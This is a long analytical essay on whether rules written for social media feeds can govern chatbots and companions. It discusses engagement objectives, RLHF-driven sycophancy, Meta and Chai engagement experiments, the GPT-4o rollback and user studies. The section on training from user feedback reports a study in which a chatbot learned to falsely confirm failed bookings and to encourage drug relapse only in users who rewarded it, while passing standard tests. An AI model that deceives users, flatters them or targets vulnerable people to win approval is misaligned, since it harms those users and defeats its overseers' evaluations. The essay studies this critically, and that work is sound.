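# What the Regulation of Recommender Feeds Teaches About Governing the Objectives of AI Assistants and Companions

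## Feeds, chatbots and the rules written for feeds

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will react to each one. Recommender systems pick the posts on Facebook and X and the next video on TikTok and YouTube. Since about 2022, lawmakers in the European Union, American states and a few other countries have written rules for these systems, mostly out of concern about compulsive use, children and divisive material. Chatbots now raise some of the same concerns, and legislators have started to write similar rules for them.

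### What a feed maximizes

Companies judge a feed largely by engagement, which is measured use of the service, such as clicks, replies, session length and return visits. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) explains that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on the tweet for at least two minutes. Such software typically multiplies the estimated chance of each reaction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring item first. The user's response then becomes data for the next prediction. The *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), which the Harvard public health program STRIPED wrote for judges, calls these systems adaptive prediction loops and distinguishes them from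 search and from chronological feeds.

A system's objective is the quantity its makers build or train it to maximize. For a feed like Twitter's, that quantity is predicted engagement. The company may care about advertising revenue, happy users, or both, but it uses engagement as a proxy for these because engagement is easy to count.

Treating engagement as a sign of user benefit assumes that what people do shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A party guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

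Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one ("system 1") moves straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective one ("system 2") decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, which happens after any given item with probability 1 − *q*. Each item also takes time the person could have spent on something else, and *W* is the value of that alternative. Without system 1, people consume 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gain *v* − *W* from each, so they are better off if *q* rises and sessions get longer. With system 1, they consume another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average after they have had enough. These extra items give them no value, and they lose *W* on each.

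Suppose, for illustration, that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5, and a person has had enough after ten items on average. With no impulsive consumption, the session lasts ten items and the net gain is 5. If the platform finds content that raises *p* to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the net gain shrinks to 1. At a *p* of 0.9, the session would run to 19 items at a net loss of 4, so a person who can foresee this stays away. Engagement therefore rises with *p* and then drops to zero, which is how the model accounts for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

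Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to please its users. It harms them by mistaking their behavior for their preferences, so changing its business model would not by itself remove the harm. They allow that engagement can be a good guide when users spend more time on content because they value it, but session length alone does not show the platform whether that is why they stayed.

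Evidence from real feeds is also mixed. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users, collected each person's top ten tweets from the engagement-based ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it picked also expressed more anger. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so time spent and stated value diverged for political tweets but not overall.

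*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants attributed this mismatch to the feed's ranking. When asked to build a feed for an invented user, they produced one with better sources and found it more satisfying than a feed that maximized engagement. Because the researchers selected only people who showed the mismatch, the results are evidence of how people understand it, not of how common it is.

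### Assistants and companions

An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot that a company offers mainly for tasks and questions. A companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known products sold for this purpose, but ChatGPT is also a companion for anyone who uses it that way.

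Many people use general-purpose chatbots as companions. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a commission that studies technology policy for the Virginia legislature, cites a 2025 British survey in which 79% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a companion and the one they favored was ChatGPT. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. JCOTS concluded that the distinction between companion products and general-purpose chatbots has little meaning for policy. It did find, however, that companion products responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies in about 22% of cases, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots.

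OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story from early December 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that the true number of people may be lower, since one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. ChatGPT has still grown faster than Facebook, which took eight and a half years to reach a billion weekly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

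About half of adults in the United States use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to Pew surveys that JCOTS cites. Among Americans aged 13 to 17, 64% use chatbots, and 28% do so almost daily. Estimates of how many teenagers use companions vary widely with the definition. Only 9% told Pew that they used Character.AI, while a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, found that 72% had used an "AI companion" of some kind. People may spend longer on dedicated companion products. *AI companions*, by Demanuele and Arai, cites early reports that active users of Character.AI spend an average of two hours a day on it.

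*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares chatbots and feeds feature by feature. A feed connects users with other people and serves an endless stream of content, while a chatbot is itself the conversation partner and usually gives one answer and waits. Both record what users do and adapt to them over time, and users can't see how either one works. Appel judged most of the differences to be matters of degree. One difference that seemed clear in 2024 was funding, since social media relied on advertising and chatbots leaned toward subscriptions. That difference has since blurred. *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), by the law professor Gaia Bernstein, describes companies that make AI companions turning increasingly to advertising.

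The chips problem can also arise in a conversation. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) applies a model with the same two selves to a therapy chatbot. The reflective self decides whether to start a session in a given mode, the impulsive self determines how long it lasts, and the algorithm chooses the default mode each week. If the algorithm favors whichever mode produces the longest conversations, it can settle on one that helps the patient less. This result is theoretical, and whether real chatbots have such an objective depends on how developers train them, particularly on what they do with users' reactions.

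### The tools of feed regulation

Three of the main tools come from the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA). The most basic is disclosure. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, meaning the criteria that count most in deciding what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any settings that let users change these parameters.

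The DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that works without profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's preferences or behavior. A feed that shows the newest posts first would qualify.

Those same large platforms must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, including risks to minors and mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. They then pay independent auditors to check whether they have complied.

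Limits on addictive design intervene more directly in how the product works. Addictive design means interface or system features, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, that are likely to make people use a product in ways they would not choose on reflection. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars social media companies from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. It defines these broadly as feeds that rank posts using data about the user. The Act also restricts notifications at night unless a parent consents.

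Other rules for minors restrict access. Australia requires major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, so the platforms must establish or estimate users' ages. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* lists warning labels, age-appropriate design codes and enhanced liability among the other approaches American states have tried.

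### Selecting and composing

All these tools were developed for systems that select content other people made and determine who sees it and in what order. A regulator can therefore ask for the ranking criteria or demand a different order. A chatbot writes each reply in response to one person, so it has no stock of finished replies to sort by date instead. Can rules made for feeds govern systems that write the content themselves?

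It is not obvious which area of law covers the newer systems. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) says companions might count as consumer products, online platforms, medical tools, something like relationships, or agents acting for their users. According to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), companions produce a dependency like that of social media but do not fall under social media regulation, and they affect mental health but do not count as medical devices.

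In an earlier essay, *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, Bernstein argued for reusing the feed rules. Bernstein says companion companies have much the same business model as social media companies and design their products to maximize time spent, so lawmakers can adapt existing duties of care or loyalty, limits on addictive features, risk assessments, minimum ages and parental monitoring. A limit on notifications, for example, would stop a companion from constantly seeking a child's attention. Bernstein also sees a need for new rules on human-sounding voices, heavy praise and declarations of attachment, which have no counterpart in a feed. Parental monitoring may work less well for companions, because a child can talk to a chatbot in private while social media involves other people. Much of the argument concerns timing, because regulators acted on social media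 only after companies had built their businesses around engagement, which companion companies have not yet fully done.

Demanuele and Arai, policy researchers at the University of Toronto, likewise think there is still time to act early. JCOTS draws its lessons from the politics of social media: voluntary commitments mostly failed, conclusive science came too slowly to guide policy, and companies held the data that outsiders needed.

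In *Governing AI Companionship*, Guan Yue Wu (2026) is more selective about which social media rules can apply to companions. Wu thinks age restrictions and notice-and-takedown (removing harmful content once someone reports it) can, though the available technology limits how well anyone can enforce them. Wu expects antitrust measures and litigation to help against addictive design, but considers the effect of legislation uncertain. Wu also identifies problems outside the scope of social media regulation, such as the social power that companion companies may accumulate. Bernstein has also moved beyond the rules written for feeds, arguing in the 2026 paper that existing proposals deal with harms one at a time. Bernstein proposes treating companions more like drugs or medical devices, with approval before launch and recall afterward.

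The case against applying feed rules to chatbots comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accepts that recent suicides and violent incidents show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are recycling social media policies that never worked. According to the paper, age checks for all users reduce adults' privacy, most people ignore warning labels, and children get around time limits by opening more accounts. It also argues that research does not support the language of addiction, and that vague duties to prevent "harm" push companies to block useful conversations about mental health or sexuality. ITIF regards chatbots and social media as vastly different products. It would prefer a signal on the device that marks a user as a child, better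 parental controls, crisis protocols and more research. It would still carry over a rule from older media by requiring chatbots to label paid content, just as search engines and influencers must.

The two camps differ most sharply over what users' choices show. ITIF notes that when Meta offered a chronological feed in 2023, many people preferred the algorithmic one. It makes the same argument about sycophancy, when chatbots agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, ITIF argues, so a ban would take away something they value. Anyone persuaded by Kleinberg and colleagues would expect that preference, because people can choose on impulse what they would reject on reflection. But ITIF can point to Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, in which users, on reflection, did not object to what the algorithm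 had picked for them, political tweets aside.

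## How user feedback becomes a chatbot's training objective

Social media companies and chatbot companies collect many of the same reactions, such as likes, replies and return visits. A feed uses them to decide what to show next, while a chatbot developer can use them to change the chatbot itself. The developer can do this at several points, some much harder for a regulator to find than others.

### From ranking scores to rewards

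X published the code for its main feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes the usual weighted sum of predicted reactions:

score = *w*₁ × P(reaction 1) + *w*₂ × P(reaction 2) + …

Here P is the estimated chance of a reaction and *w* is its weight. According to a guide to the code on the documentation site Mintlify, reactions such as sharing a post or following its author have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. If X doubled the weight on shares, people would see a different selection the next time they opened the app, even though the posts themselves had not changed.

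A chatbot has no posts to score, so its developer has to set its objective through training. The developer starts with a model that can predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. The next step is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the chatbot to produce replies that people are likely to prefer.

RLHF begins with comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a numerical score, *r*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

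P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The predicted chance that people choose response A over response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these percentages fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't account for why people chose a response, so if they tend to like responses that agree with them, the model gives those responses higher scores.

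The developer then trains the chatbot against the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × drift from the starting model

Drift, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is how far the chatbot's probabilities of giving various replies have moved from those of the model before RLHF. The penalty matters because a reward model becomes unreliable on replies unlike those in its training data. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets training push harder toward high scores.

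In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(β × *r*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability from low-scoring kinds of reply to high-scoring ones.

From this, Shapira and colleagues work out when RLHF makes a chatbot more sycophantic. For a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, they divide the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when the endorsing replies have the higher average value of exp(β × *r*). Under light training, this happens when the endorsing replies have the higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few endorsing replies with extremely high rewards can make endorsement more common even if the correcting replies have the higher average reward.

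To see how often reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the chatbot's correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters rewarded.

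Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that bias will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone with a misconception may prefer an answer that agrees with it. A paid annotator often won't have that misconception. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this, but a thumbs up in a chatbot app always comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Thumbs up, product tests and retention

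Suppose a developer adds thumbs-up data to an existing measure of quality:

score = quality + *w* × chance of a thumbs up

A user asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. A candid reply, which points out the flaw, has a quality of 0.9 and a 0.55 chance of a thumbs up. A flattering reply has a quality of 0.6 and a 0.85 chance. Each reply's score is its quality plus *w* times its chance of a thumbs up. If *w* is 0.5, the candid reply scores 1.175 and the flattering reply scores 1.025. They tie at 1.45 when *w* is 1, and the flattering reply scores higher when *w* is above 1.

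RLHF shifts probabilities, so flattery can become more common well before that point. Suppose the starting model gives these two replies equally often and β is 5. By the rule above, the trained chatbot would flatter the user 18% of the time with no thumbs-up term, 32% with *w* at 0.5, and 82% with *w* at 2. A developer who checked only which reply scored higher would find nothing wrong at 0.5, even though the chatbot would flatter users nearly twice as often as it would with no thumbs-up term.

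Meta has run a real version of this experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand received one. They combined the Love model's score with scores from reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and trained three versions of the chatbot with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on Love. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

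With the lower weight, Love reactions rose by 9.7% and the average helpfulness score fell by 4%. With the higher weight, Love reactions rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The replies became more cheerful, and at the higher weight the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation and the reward model had learned this pattern. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training for approval seems to have discouraged long conversations, so a rule against maximizing session length would not have covered it.

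User behavior can also determine which model a company releases. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to randomly chosen users, leaves others with the old one and compares how the two groups behave. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta used such tests to develop the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, both how regularly people used the characters during a test week and how much they used them if they used them at all.

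Training needs a score for each reply, so a developer can't use a week's engagement figures directly. Meta's team therefore paid annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, trained reward models on their choices and used these to train the chatbot. In the A/B tests, seven of eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025 increased both measures, regularity by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%. The exception was the fifth version. Its replies scored much better than its predecessor's on the reward model, but people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against an imperfect reward model, and afterward treated very high scores as a warning.

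The same team did not use thumbs-up data in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common, so a model trained on those reactions would learn to flatter. The team used predictions of a thumbs up, and of whether the user would keep talking, only to help pick examples for an earlier stage of training. A ban on using thumbs-up data as a reward would therefore have changed little at Meta, which still aimed for engagement and judged new versions by it. Nie and colleagues report that the model followed instructions better and made fewer needless refusals, but they did not measure whether users were better off.

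Retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, is harder to train on because it takes weeks to observe and depends on much more than one reply. Developers can instead use a faster signal that correlates with it. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly for this reason. New users who gave Love reactions to a share of replies ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but because of it, a business target influenced the choice of reward.

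### Chai's engagement experiments

An early public example comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make these chatbots as engaging as possible without paying annotators. The researchers labeled past replies by what the user did next. A reply counted as good if, for example, the user kept talking or did not press the button for a new answer.

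They trained a small reward model on these labels. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot stayed the same. The researchers then gave separate groups of new users different reward models for 30 days and compared these groups with one that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
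|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The training target that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. "Engagement" can therefore refer to objectives that produce different chatbots, and a law that uses the word without defining it leaves unclear which ones it covers. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to chatbots they enjoy and return to them more often. The experiment did not test this assumption, which is the same inference the host makes about the potato chips.

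### What training on user feedback can produce

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines how badly training on user feedback can go. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on good and bad ratings of its replies. Another language model played the users and gave the ratings, because exposing real people to the results would have been unethical. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the situations before the retraining began.

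In one set of conversations, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the error. After training, it falsely confirmed bookings or tried to talk users out of the trip. In another set, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as returning to drugs. Some of them gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

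The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot still gave those users harmful encouragement, while giving the others suitable advice. Nobody had programmed it to single them out. The conversations contained clues about which responses each user would reward, and treating the two groups differently earned the highest total score. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this chatbot from the original.

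Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Harmful behavior in the therapy conversations persisted even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations but steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

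These results depend on how the simulated users rated replies, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The study shows what training can do if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would. Han and colleagues later ran a test on real users and found milder changes, mainly cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, with the largest increases in Love reactions in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But an average over a million prompts could easily hide a change that affects a few vulnerable people.

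### The GPT-4o update

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their study, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began the release on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

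In its first, brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the invented example, this corresponds to raising *w* relative to quality. OpenAI called this an early assessment and also suspected that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations contributed to sycophancy in some cases. Neither account gives the weights or reports an experiment that isolates the effect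 of the thumbs-up signal.

The failure to catch the problem before release is better documented. Automated test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, while users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

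OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs up and thumbs down, along with usage and direct comparisons. User approval therefore helped both to train the model and to judge whether the training had gone well. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test even if its advice is bad. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

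OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but the effect of that promise depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Asking people weeks later whether the advice helped would provide information that a thumbs up does not contain, while counting how many still use ChatGPT would measure retention again. Meta's team, by contrast, made engagement its declared goal for the AI characters, so leading developers disagree about what user behavior should be used for.

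### Advertising and subscriptions

Feeds maximize engagement largely because they earn money from advertising. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that session length and return visits represent attention that companies can sell to advertisers. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, add that a company with a free product can't charge users more for improving it, so it has reason to design for advertisers, especially if users have few alternatives.

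Under a flat subscription, each additional message uses computing power but brings in no extra revenue, so the company gains little from long conversations themselves. It does need customers to renew, which gives it a reason to care about retention and perhaps about users' attachment to the chatbot. With advertising, the company has a reason to want long conversations as well.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce advertising in the free version of ChatGPT. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) argues that advertising exposes chatbots to the pressures that made social media worse. People stay on a social network because their friends are there. Chatbots don't have that advantage, but emotional attachment could keep people using them instead. Attachment also keeps people talking and encourages them to share intimate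 details that make advertising more valuable.

Goutbeek cites OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o as evidence that attachment affects business decisions. OpenAI restored the model within days of retiring it, after users who had bonded with it were upset. Replika likewise restored erotic role-play after users reacted to its removal as if they had lost a partner. Neither case shows that the company trained its chatbot to create attachment. Goutbeek's wider argument is a prediction based on the history of social media, and Goutbeek offers no evidence that advertising has changed how OpenAI trains ChatGPT.

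OpenAI has committed to labeling advertisements and keeping them separate from ChatGPT's answers. That addresses the main concern of *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026), which calls for the law to prohibit undisclosed promotion inside companion conversations, including in paid products. Separating advertisements from answers protects the content of a reply, but it doesn't remove the incentive to prolong the conversation, because even clearly labeled advertisements earn more if the user stays longer.

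### Differences that matter for law

Revenue is one difference between feeds and chatbots. Others come from the technology.

A chatbot's objective can affect every part of a reply, including how much praise it contains, whether it mentions a risk, and whether it ends with a question, whereas a feed's objective leaves the posts unchanged. There is normally no list of rejected replies for a regulator to examine.

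Feeds and chatbots also apply their objectives at different times. X applies its weights whenever it ranks posts, and its engineers can change them between one visit and the next. In RLHF, the developer applies the weights during training. By the time anyone talks to the chatbot, only their effects remain, spread across billions of internal numbers, none of which is a setting for flattery. Changing the objective means retraining the model or going back to an older one. OpenAI could soften GPT-4o's behavior overnight with new instructions, but it had to replace the model to undo the training. Chai's system is an exception because it scored four finished replies each time, and the company could have switched the scoring off. Rules written for ranking would fit such a design fairly well.

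Chatbot conversations are private. Many people see the same popular post, and researchers can ask volunteers to share their feeds, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who may be the person least likely to object to it. This privacy matters to regulators because, as Williams and colleagues' 2% result shows, a chatbot can treat nearly everyone well and still do harm that ordinary tests miss.

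Milli and colleagues' audit used the newest tweets as a baseline, but a chatbot has no chronological version. The nearest equivalent may be the model before RLHF. Shapira and colleagues use it that way when they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a user's false belief. They set the penalty just high enough that the trained chatbot endorses such beliefs no more often than the starting model did. But the starting model may already be sycophantic, and the researchers have not tested the correction in practice. The correction also requires software that can reliably recognize agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief or a reply endorses it by omission.

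## Measured effects of flattering and attention-seeking chatbots on users

Training on user feedback can make a chatbot flatter people or show them affection. To justify a rule against this, a regulator needs to know how it affects users. Experiments provide good evidence that users prefer flattering replies when they read them, and fairly good evidence that these replies change users' judgments and intentions in the short term. Evidence of lasting harm, such as greater loneliness or dependence after months of such replies, is much weaker, and most of it comes from comparing people who chose to use chatbots heavily with people who did not.

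### What users prefer

The clearest evidence on flattering advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed their behavior in 51% of cases.

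They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's actions. The endorsing version agreed with people about as often as commercial chatbots do.

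Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and the chatbot 6 to 9% higher in trustworthiness. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, although it was only agreeing with them.

Milli and colleagues detected unwanted political tweets on Twitter by asking users what they wanted to see. Their experiment is more realistic than most chatbot trials because it used Twitter's own ranking and each person's own feed, though it measured only immediate reactions. The same method would not expose sycophancy, because people say they like a flattering reply, and the reply has already influenced the judgment they use to rate it.

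Asking later may help. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it joked, simulated emotion, talked about itself and showed an interest in the user.

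To control this behavior precisely, the researchers trained a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to the model's internal activations while it wrote. They multiplied the vector by a factor, λ. At 0 the model behaved as usual, at +1 it was very warm, and at −1 it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five values of λ, and also randomized the topic (personal matters or British policy debates) and whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations.

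In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people had tired of the warm chatbots and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. Warmth never made the chatbot seem clearly more helpful. Ratings of single replies, as in RLHF, therefore measure the appeal of warmth near its peak.

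Even at the start, participants liked a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 best, and the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own chatbot at a setting of 0.28. This is below the 0.5 that participants liked best, so developers who test for immediate appeal may still have reason to make their models warmer.

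### Judgments after a single conversation

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed their answers compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale and as a percentage.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
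|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% apologized or admitted fault after critical chatbot replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. The letters come closest to measuring behavior in these experiments. The other results are ratings people gave right after one conversation, and the researchers did not check later whether participants had reconciled with the other person.

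The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because readers often took Cheng and colleagues' attempts at neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, not from flattery making them less so. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the criticism was deserved. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, so a participant who felt more in the right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot may have been right.

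Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much. A warm, humanlike tone did not change a reply's influence either. Rules that require chatbots to tell users they are machines, or to sound more like machines, would therefore probably not protect users from bad advice that agrees with them.

Evidence from education is similar but weaker. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that learners who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic depended on it more and felt less autonomous, while those who felt that it challenged them showed the opposite pattern. These are associations between learners' impressions, and dependent learners may perceive their tutors differently.

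### Attachment over a month

Kirk and colleagues designed their trial around a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person can crave an experience that has stopped being pleasant. The researchers measured wanting by asking participants every week how sad they felt when their conversations ended.

Relationship-seeking chatbots increased this sadness by 6 points out of 100. They also made people feel 10 points better understood and slightly more reliant on the chatbot. Over the month the sadness grew, especially with the warmer chatbots, while the feeling of being understood declined. By the end, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. In a separate trial with 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, warmth had no such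 effect a month later.

In the main trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The figure was one in 11 when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is only a trend in questionnaire answers, so it isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

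The researchers also offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. About 44% accepted, but on average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. This was the trial's main measure of behavior rather than self-report, and it supports the claim about attachment less clearly than the questionnaires do.

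Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but memory had no effect on most outcomes. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalized to them than the others did. A warm manner can apparently make users feel known without any stored data.

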